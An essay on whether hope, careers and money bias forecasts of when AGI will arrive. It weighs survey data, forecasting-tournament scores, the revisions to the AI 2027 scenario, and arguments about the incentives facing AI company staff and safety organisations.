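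The pattern can also appear when forecasters of about the same age agree on a date. Kelly remarked that the baby boomers, born around 1950, would mostly be dead by 2040, and that 2040 was the average predicted date for the singularity. He also noted that forecasters expected China's economy to overtake America's and the world's population to peak at about that time. A wish to escape death wouldn't explain the population forecast. Perhaps 2040 was a round number at a comfortable distance, and many of the people writing about the future in 2007 were boomers.

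### Newer surveys

Surveys avoid some of these problems, and the ones that bear on age give the law little support. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers to test what predicted their dates for human-level AI, with years since first degree as a stand-in for age. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave significantly earlier dates than those who had studied in North America. In a further model, which included how good or bad people expected the effects of such AI to be, the only significant predictor was whether the question gave a year and asked for a probability or gave a probability and asked for a year.

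A more direct test of wishful thinking is whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner, which AI Impacts had proposed checking. In the 2019 survey, the two expectations were not significantly related.

A LessWrong reader plotted answers from a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers and found that those with more years in the field gave slightly later dates, though the trend was nearly flat. In *2025 in ai predictions*, a LessWrong collection of recent forecasts, a commenter had the impression that older people, usually researchers, expected slower progress. Both trends are the opposite of what the law predicts. But the collection is a convenience sample, and years in the field are only a rough guide to age.

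The 2011 survey of LessWrong readers doesn't fit the looser claim that rationalists predict AI within their own lifetimes. The median age was 25, and the median date for the singularity was 2080. One reader estimated that the typical respondent would live another 50 years and die in 2061, 19 years before that date. The median date had also moved later since 2009, when it was 2067. But a quarter of respondents in 2011 gave 2050 or earlier, and those who planned on cryonics had less need to survive until the date they predicted. Another reader pointed out that the surveys record both age and predicted date, so anyone could check whether the two are correlated.

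### A test that could still work

The loose version is becoming useless as a test because many forecasts now give dates that are so near. Every group of experts covered in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* had moved its estimates earlier. In 2025 the median date for AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus was 2031. Almost anyone under 75 can expect to be alive then, so a forecaster who says 2031 will satisfy the loose version whether she wants AGI, fears it or doesn't care.

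PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* describes a survey of 2,778 researchers who had presented work at leading AI conferences. Even 2047, a later date than some predict, is within the expected lifetime of most people now under 59. The strict version has a related problem, because a prediction of AGI in five years can meaningfully match the predictor's lifespan only if they have about five years left to live, and few such people appear in surveys of AI researchers.

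A better test would follow the same people over time and record how their dates change when their life expectancy does. A serious diagnosis changes a forecaster's stake in an early date within a day, without changing her birth year or her memories of the 1980s. Suppose dates for AGI have a standard deviation of 15 years between people, while one person's date typically moves by about five years between two surveys. A study comparing 50 newly ill people with 50 healthy ones would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about eight years. If it instead compared each ill person's new date with her old one, and used a large healthy group to correct for AI news in the meantime, it would have the same chance of detecting a shift of about two years.

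Researchers have surveyed the same AI forecasters more than once. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, they matched the answers of 49 people to those the same people had given three years earlier. They believed no one had done this before for AI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a larger effort in 2026. Adding questions about health and expected lifespan would take little extra work, but a group of 49 would include too few new diagnoses to be useful.

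An ill person might start predicting an earlier date for AI for good reasons, such as something she learned from reading about AI in medicine. Researchers could also ask her when people will land on Mars, which wouldn't help her. If she moved both dates earlier, the illness might have changed how she thinks about the future in general. Researchers would also need to ask whether she expects AI to cause a catastrophe, since someone who thinks it will probably kill everyone may not want it sooner even if she is dying. Some people would brace for disappointment and predict later dates, so researchers should measure the spread of the changes as well as the average.

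Genetic testing would come closest to an experiment. The child of a parent with Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a test can show whether she has. Researchers could ask people to predict a date for AGI before and after they took the test. Chance alone would determine who tested positive, so those who did should otherwise be similar to those who didn't. Few of them would be AI forecasters, but they wouldn't need expertise to show whether a threat to someone's life changes her predicted date.

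## Comparing forecasters with different stakes and scoring their forecasts

Researchers can also look for the effect of personal stakes by comparing forecasts from groups whose stakes differ, such as AI company employees, academic researchers and skilled forecasters. If stakes bias AI timelines, these groups should give different dates, and the more biased groups should score worse when the questions resolve.

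If forecasters with different stakes predict different dates, that alone is only weak evidence of bias, because selection or better information could also explain the difference. Scoring the forecasts helps to distinguish bias from better information, since better information should make a forecast more accurate and bias should usually make it less accurate.

### The old two-decade gap

In a later version of the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used, researchers who worked on AGI gave median dates about 20 years earlier than other AI researchers, who gave earlier dates than people outside the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* attributes much of this to selection, arguing that optimists are more likely to enter the field and that how soon people expect AGI depends partly on temperament as well as knowledge. AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could also explain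 the gap.

AI Impacts attributed most of the error to the AGI researchers because there were so few of them. If AGI researchers make up a tenth of all researchers and give dates 20 years earlier than the rest, their dates are 18 years earlier than the overall average, while the others' are only two years later. AI and AGI researchers had made most of the predictions on record, so AI Impacts concluded that these predictions were too early by something on the order of decades.

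AI Impacts also listed reasons why early dates reach the public more often. People who expect AI later have less reason to say so, and publishers have less reason to print their predictions. People who compile predictions can also miss late ones. For example, Mitch Kapor made a well-known bet with Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but the collection recorded a prediction by Kurzweil and none by Kapor. Public statements gave earlier dates than surveys did, but AI Impacts very roughly estimated the difference at less than a decade.

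The selection argument is still plausible, but later surveys have weakened its conclusion about the size of the effect. AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times, asking when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, gives the median answers as 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The wider field's median has moved 19 years earlier, almost the whole gap that AI Impacts had attributed to the optimism of AGI researchers.

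Such machines don't exist yet, so nobody knows which group was closer, and the conference authors aren't the same people as those in the old collection. But AI Impacts had measured the gap between the groups and assumed that the larger group was nearly right. Anyone who corrected for bias by adding 20 years to an AGI researcher's date would have moved towards a view that the wider field has since abandoned.

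### Recent forecasts by different groups

The next table compares recent median forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, recruited its respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X.

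| Who answered | When | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,580 conference and journal authors | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| 421 AI Digest respondents | Around the start of 2025 | The same | 2030 |
| Experts on the Institute's panel | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 |
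| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same as for the panel's experts | 2047 |

The AI Digest respondents gave a median date 12 years earlier than the conference authors did, though both groups were asked about the same kind of machine at about the same time. Of the groups compared here, the AI Digest respondents are the closest to a sample of the AI safety community. Most had some experience in AI, but not much. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Hope is therefore an odd explanation for their early dates, though people who dread AGI can still have careers that depend on its being near. Selection could easily explain the dates, since people who think AI is decades away rarely subscribe to newsletters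 about its progress.

The wording of the question affects forecasts more than any of these differences between groups. When AI Impacts asked the conference authors when machines would be able to automate every occupation, the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than the median for every task. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey couldn't fully explain the gap. Someone who compared one group's answer about tasks with another's about occupations could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a bias.

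The Institute asked the panel when more than half its members would agree that AGI exists, supposing this happens before 2100. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 and five years of argument about whether it counts should therefore answer 2045. Readers had already objected to how the Institute reported a similar question. In the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, they said the Institute had asked people to predict the panel's later verdict on the speed of progress but had reported their answers as if they were ordinary probabilities, and the Institute corrected the report.

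Even so, when the experts and superforecasters answered the same question, the experts' median was three years later than the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on a question about when AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the experts said 2030 and the superforecasters 2028. Many of the experts have built careers on AI. If such careers made people expect faster progress, it's strange that the superforecasters, most of whom don't have them, expected it sooner.

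Employees of the leading AI companies are the most interesting group, because they have the most money at stake and the best information, but they are also the hardest to survey. AI Impacts probably reached too few of them, because it recruits from conferences where their employers now publish less. We mostly have statements instead. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote that some company researchers they respected expected AI to automate AI research even sooner than the three of them did, while many others expected it later.

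Opinions among rationalists vary too. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median is later than the typical AI Digest respondent's, even though his definition is less demanding.

A looser definition of AGI can lead people to conclude that it already exists. In October 2026, Cybernews, a technology news site, asked 103 AI researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's Romanian report on the poll, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought such a system already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years.

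In a 2026 study of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public by Ezra Karger and colleagues, the AI experts expected the largest boost to economic growth. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, attributes this partly to "talking your own book", or promoting views that serve your own interests. He may be right about growth, but the public, which has no such stake, was like the experts more inclined than superforecasters to expect rapid AI progress by 2030. The study also pooled 27 people from the AI industry with 25 AI policy specialists. Comparing these two groups would have tested his suspicion better, since both know the subject but only the industry group sells AI.

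### Who underestimated AI progress

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, offers the cleanest scores because the organisers fixed the questions years before anyone knew the answers. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on various risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, that have resolved. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

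| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results weren't independent, because the same wave of language models produced them all. Together they are closer to the evidence of a single result, which favours the experts by between two and four to one. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

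The AI experts may have been lucky as well as better informed. On climate technology, experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic, and the experts were more so. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air was about twice the superforecasters' forecast, and both were at least 30 times too high. If people who enter a field tend to be optimistic about it, as AI Impacts supposed, that optimism would have made the experts' forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in climate technology.

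Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Accuracy also had no clear relationship with people's estimates of long-term risks, so we can't use the tournament to decide whose probability of catastrophe to believe.

AI Digest's survey tests people with early timelines more directly, because its respondents also predicted what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored the predictions together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*.

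| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
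| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

If wishes or fears had inflated these people's view of AI, they should have overestimated its progress. They overestimated progress on one benchmark, clearly underestimated it on two, and were almost exactly right on the rest. They also underestimated revenue by nearly half. But they expected three times as much public concern as there was, perhaps because they and their friends talk about AI so much. Respondents who expected machines that could do everything by 2030 scored slightly worse than those who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

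They also did better on FrontierMath than forecasters who answered months later. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the Institute's panel in August 2025 and predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most of the panel. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. He writes that you'd have done pretty well by assuming that whatever those leaders promised in six months would take between six and 18. Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive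 by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to grade. But he graded his own as too slow, and the tournament supports his ranking of experts above superforecasters.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted rapid progress of this kind, a forecast that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

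Todd attributes his own errors to how he extrapolated trends and read benchmark scores, not to motives. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also read scores too literally. Benchmarks follow the kind of curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be much closer to a high one than it looks.

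### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast from the AI safety community. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors described month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They have said that 2027 was their most likely year, but that their medians were later because their forecasts included a long tail of later dates. Many readers still took the title as a prediction.

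In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In the scenario, AI takes over coding about 21 months after publication and becomes superintelligent about 33 months after. At 65% of that pace, these milestones would take roughly 32 and 51 months, arriving in late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slightly later dates because they thought growth in computing power would slow.

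Their misses went in both directions. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. They had also expected OpenAI to reach a valuation of $500 billion four months before it did. But its revenue, about $20 billion a year, was slightly higher than the $18 billion they had forecast. Grading your own forecasts is an obvious opportunity for motivated cognition. They could have reported 75% or more by averaging over individual predictions instead of categories, but they thought that method was worse and used the less flattering figure.

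By then they had already pushed their dates back. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article, said the team now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus took the change as vindication and wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade.

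Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland then moved their forecasts earlier for the Automated Coder, their term for the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April they gave mid-2028 and mid-2030, citing faster progress on long coding tasks. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put real progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace and gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland.

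In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from its own AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution to research speed five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an acceleration that large below 4%. They now all expect AI to surpass a company's whole human research staff in 2027. Since they also call for a pause, they don't seem to be predicting what they want.

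Revisions in both directions are a mildly good sign. An unbiased forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she could, she would make it now. Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved later and then earlier, and they published the first change although it invited ridicule. The conference authors' medians moved earlier in every survey after the first, which suggests that their original dates were too late. But 12 of the 19 years of that shift came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT surprised almost everyone at once, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks.

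Whether *AI 2027* is now ahead of events or behind them depends on whose data you trust. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the scenario or METR's benchmark trend implies, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it hasn't released comparable detail. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's estimate relies entirely on evidence from Anthropic, which redacted the most important parts as commercially sensitive.

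That leaves outsiders with loose evidence, which is where wishes have the most influence by Kunda's account. It also shows how much inside information can matter. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was faster than that. Outsiders could reasonably have discounted those claims because the insiders had a stake, but if METR's estimate is right, that would have been a mistake.

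### Forecasts that were too early

The results look very different for famous predictions than for surveys. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five that had resolved by September 2026, four had failed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said that AI would make radiologists obsolete by about 2021. Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Amodei had expected AI to be writing 90% of code.

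These misses differ in size. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes the head of Anthropic's coding product saying in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Amodei's forecast was therefore late by months at most for Anthropic, though other companies were further behind. Hospitals, however, still employ radiologists five years after Hinton's date. In January 2026 Amodei also said that AI was six to 12 months away from doing most software engineering from start to finish, so that forecast can soon be scored.

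The ledger and the surveys disagree partly because of the publication effects that AI Impacts described. A prediction has to be dramatic to count as loud, and dramatic predictions tend to be early. Also, until AGI exists, graders can mark an AGI date wrong only after it has passed, so every confirmed error is a date that was too early. They can already mark Musk's date wrong, for example, but not a date of 2098. Grading forecasts of things AI has already done creates the opposite skew, because the errors it finds are mostly forecasts that were too late. The tournament and the AI Digest survey avoid both problems because their organisers chose the questions in advance and graded them regardless of the outcome.

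### What the errors imply about hope

The forecasters who gave late dates made large errors without any obvious stake in being late. Superforecasters have usually learned to predict that little will change, which works well in politics. In the tournament, individual forecasters couldn't beat a simple rule that predicted no change. That habit would explain why superforecasters gave late dates for AI, even if they had no motive to. They also seem to have learned from their errors. Among members of the Institute's panel who answered twice, nine months apart, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did.

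Forecasters who gave early dates may have been biased even if they came closer to the truth. Suppose that everyone's method makes their dates L years too late, and that hope makes some people's dates h years earlier. The hopeful people miss by |L − h| years and the others by L, so the hopeful people are more accurate whenever h is less than 2L. For example, if the shared error is ten years and hope makes dates five years earlier, the hopeful people miss by five years and the others by ten. Company leaders could fit this description, since they were the only group in Todd's comparison whose forecasts were too early, and they still came closer than people with nothing to gain.

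The forecasting record is evidence against the idea that early dates are merely a product of hope. The AI Digest respondents closely predicted several of the next year's benchmark scores, which hope alone would not have helped them do. If wishes have the modest effect found in experiments on sports and markets, they would shift a date for AGI by about three years, too little to explain why the AI Digest respondents' median was 12 years earlier than the conference authors'. How people extrapolate trends is therefore a better starting point for explaining the disagreement about timelines than what they want.

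None of these scores tests the step from benchmarks to AGI, where wishes have the most room to affect a forecast. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland at one time gave a median of around 2031 for AGI, while Erdil has argued that it is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI. They could agree on every benchmark score for the next two years and still disagree about when AGI will arrive, so no benchmark result could show whether either of them had based his date on what he wished for.

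## Arguments from careers, money and standing

People who suspect a forecast is biased often ask who would gain from it. AI companies need investors, safety organisations need donors, and professors need their colleagues' respect. These incentives are easy to point out, but it is also easy to list only those of people one already disagrees with.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", Jessica Taylor, who had worked on AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people were under pressure to believe AGI was near. She said funders give more to projects that promise AGI soon than to projects that promise it in 50 years. Some people wouldn't publish their reasons for expecting AGI soon, in case those reasons helped someone build it, so outsiders couldn't check them. Critics also faced hostility, and Taylor cited the replies Gary Marcus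 received on Twitter when he wrote about the limits of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. She took a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected very early dates as a sign that these pressures were having large effects.

Scott Alexander objected in the comments that she had considered biases in only one direction. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said that most of the people he knew who argued for early dates worked at nonprofits, and that many of those she criticised were professors. He compared the essay to one that calls the Democratic Party a scam because family loyalty and advertising bias people towards it, without asking whether they also bias people towards the Republicans. He argued that if she could have written an equally compelling essay about biases towards late dates, readers should learn nothing from this one about which bias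 was larger. He also objected to the word "scam" because people might be honestly reporting the results of unconsciously biased reasoning.

Taylor replied that she couldn't have written an equally compelling essay about late dates without lying. Courts still hear cases even though a clever lawyer could argue anything, she said, because some cases turn out stronger than others. She added that finding a pressure towards late dates wouldn't make the pressure towards early dates any less real. She defended the word "scam" on the grounds that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not the person running it knows it is one.

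Other readers then supplied much of the material for the essay that Taylor said she couldn't write. One pointed out that most AI researchers believed in long timelines and associated short ones with hype. Many feared that the field would lose credibility and funding if the hype collapsed, especially those who remembered the "AI winters", when earlier booms had ended that way. Taylor had already accepted that there was pressure towards mainstream opinion, including medium and long timelines, and thought one could model it along with the other pressures. Nobody in the discussion did so, and Alexander's objection therefore still stands, because Taylor's original essay identified real pressures without showing which way they pushed on balance.

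Her evidence about critics could also be interpreted in other ways. One reader thought Marcus had annoyed people by seeming to claim he had made their points first. A researcher whose tweet she had quoted said she had taken it slightly out of context, and she added a note to the essay.

Secrecy is the hardest of her three points to dismiss. A commenter who worked at the institute but spoke for himself compared AGI to nuclear weapons, saying that it could have been dangerous for a scientist even to publish the opinion that a bomb was possible. Someone else suggested, as a compromise, that people publish their probabilities and state how much of their confidence rests on reasons they won't share. Readers could then see how much a forecast depends on trust, though they still couldn't check the hidden reasons.

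Taylor wrote that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing. So she judged the technical arguments first and used incentives to explain why other people disagreed with her, which means the incentives couldn't also be evidence that she was right. One commenter returned to the discussion six years later and admitted to having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. The commenter wrote that the boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 that people were underrating AI.

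### Who gains from which belief

Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Without such a survey, any account of the pressures is partly guesswork, but it should at least distinguish pressures on timeline forecasts from pressures on risk estimates.

| Group | Likely pressure on dates | Likely pressure on risk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | Earlier, because investors pay for fast progress | Lower, because a high risk is a reason to quit |
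| AI safety organisations | Earlier, because urgency attracts donors and recruits | Higher, for the same reason |
| Academic AI researchers | Later, because caution looks scientific and hype can end in funding cuts | Lower, because a high risk reflects badly on their life's work |
| Public critics of AI hype | Later, because they have said so for years | Lower, if they have dismissed the danger too |

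A commenter on Taylor's essay thought nonprofits and universities had even more reason than businesses to call a new technology dangerous, because they sell guidance about it. Nonprofits working on AI safety can now attract large sums. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero to build AI that is safe by design, and he reports in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

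Still, a safety organisation doesn't need AGI to be likely soon to justify its funding. In a 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade was enough to justify effective altruists' spending on it. Another replied that this depended on what happened in the other 90% of cases and on the danger from other catastrophes. But if the threshold is roughly 10%, such an organisation has a strong interest in donors not dismissing early AGI, but much less interest in whether they put the chance at 30% or 60%.

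Safety researchers can also have a sound reason to concentrate on early dates they consider unlikely. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving after 1,000 researcher-years of safety work and an 80% chance of arriving after 10,000. If the value of an extra year of work is inversely proportional to the total done before AGI arrives, the early case adds 0.2/1,000 to the expected value of a year of work now, and the late case adds 0.8/10,000. Researchers should therefore give the early case two and a half times the weight, though it is a quarter as likely. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt made a general version of this argument, which a commenter raised against Taylor. An outsider who hears researchers talk constantly about early AGI could easily mistake their priorities for their forecast.

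The obvious stake for company staff is equity. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. People sometimes infer that employees who predict imminent superintelligence are talking up the share price.

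Most employees would gain very little directly. If an employee owns $5 million of shares and her public forecast somehow raises the company's value by 0.01%, she makes $500. A founder with $20 billion of shares would make $2 million from the same increase, so the suspicion is more reasonable for the people at the top.

Equity puts more pressure on an ordinary employee's decision to stay. If she concludes that her work endangers everyone, she may feel she has to leave, and would then lose her unvested shares, her salary and daily contact with her friends. On Kunda's account, she would look for a respectable reason to stay. A low estimate of the risk would provide one, and so would a high estimate combined with the belief that the work is safer in her hands than in a competitor's. Staff can therefore give high estimates of the risk in a survey and still be biased in their own favour.

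### Zhang's critique of effective altruism

In *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, Zhang (2021) discussed the same problem from inside the movement, as an employee of Rethink Priorities. Effective altruists often work for organisations whose value depends on contested estimates, which those organisations tend to produce themselves.

One of the essay's examples, from outside the movement, is a consultant who assessed the cost-effectiveness of a medical device for a start-up that paid well and never applied pressure. Rereading the published article about ten years later, the consultant noticed that almost every choice slightly favoured the device. Peer reviewers had missed this because each estimate was reasonable by itself. If an analyst multiplies ten numbers and makes each one 5% too high, the result is 63% too high. Models of AI timelines also combine many estimates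 that are defensible individually.

Zhang expected motivated cognition to be worst where people have ideological reasons to want a particular answer, get little feedback, and rarely meet respected outsiders who disagree. Effective altruism seemed to meet all three conditions, though Zhang admitted that the list leaves out features in the movement's favour, such as its habit of open and vigorous debate.

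Mistakes alone don't show bias, so the essay looks for mistakes that favour the organisation making them. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had credited itself with changing people's plans. When a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, questioned some of those people in more detail, several said it had played a much smaller role. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, assumed 5% of its members would drop out each year, which proved optimistic. An outside reviewer also estimated that ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, was less cost-effective than ALLFED had estimated. The reviewer added that ALLFED was unusual mainly in having published an estimate that anyone could check.

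Commenters gave counterexamples. A grantmaker for AI projects reported finding nearly every intervention about as likely to do harm as good. Another reader recalled that the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, had dropped much of its early curriculum after deciding it wasn't working.

Zhang claimed only that the evidence was what one would expect if motivated reasoning were common, and later called the theoretical part of the essay stronger than the examples. A year later, Zhang accepted the further criticisms that the essay treated effective altruists as a single group, though a small core makes most of the important decisions, and that it ignored what people failed to do. Zhang also knew of no decision the essay had improved, and concluded that it probably hadn't been worth the time it took to write or read.

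Checking whether errors lean one way is still a good test, and it can be applied to timelines. The AI Digest respondents did well on it, since their errors about AI's progress in 2025 didn't lean towards overestimating it.

### Belonging, records and theories

Money is the easiest stake to see, but *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* gives more attention to people's attachment to their group, their own theories and the good opinion of those they respect.

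Group loyalty can bias judgment even when the group means almost nothing to people. Herd describes a 2026 experiment by Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, who gave people a personality test and then told them, falsely and at random, that their character matched that of a particular nation, such as France. The supposed match had a small but clear effect on which information they believed. Members of a community who share houses, employers and friends have much more to lose by disagreeing with it than the participants did.

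The rationalist and effective altruist communities reward some dissent. A reader of Zhang's essay noticed an urge to upvote it just because it was critical, and felt proud that the community welcomed such posts. The reader doubted that an outsider's attack would have done as well. If that is right, members can safely criticise how the community reasons, but find it harder to reject its main conclusions.

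Loyalty to a theory affects how people treat arguments against it. In a study by Taber and Lodge that Herd cites, participants were told to set their feelings aside. Those with strong political views and a lot of knowledge still spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. They used the time mostly to attack those arguments, averaging more than six thoughts against each one and about half a thought in its favour. Someone who has built a research career on a theory of how AI will develop has at least as much reason to look for flaws in rival theories.

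Herd also tries to estimate the combined effect such biases could have. His model multiplies small distortions in how people frame a question and how they select, evaluate and remember evidence, then counts each distortion a second time for the influence of trusted colleagues. A fairly careful scientist whose evidence supports a probability of 50% would end up at 69%, and someone in an echo chamber would end up at 97%. He stresses that many of the inputs, including the social half of the model, are guesses. Without the social half, the careful scientist would end up at about 60%.

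A public forecast creates another stake because the forecaster then has a record to defend. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a December 2025 post, describes two ways to defend one. One is to reinterpret a miss as a success. The post's example is Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code. When the forecast came due in September 2025, he said it was true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, then clarified that he meant many teams rather than all of them. The other is to keep moving the date, as Musk did when he promised self-driving Teslas within about a year, about seven years in a row.

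The post accuses people who expect AGI soon of doing the same, but its own forecast shows that sceptics can protect their records too. It says that AGI is "not even close" and that a financial bubble will burst, perhaps in six months, perhaps in three years, or at some other time. Because the forecast has no deadline, it can't be proven wrong on any particular day. The post's claim that generative AI had little practical value for businesses already looks wrong.

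### The resignations of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

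Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon is sincere, but weaker evidence that he is right, because sincere people can be mistaken and the employees who resign are likely to be among the most worried. His post drew more than 115 million views within days, so someone determined to find a motive could point to attention instead of money. Arguments from incentives have this weakness in general, because almost anyone whose opinion is widely heard has gained something by giving it.

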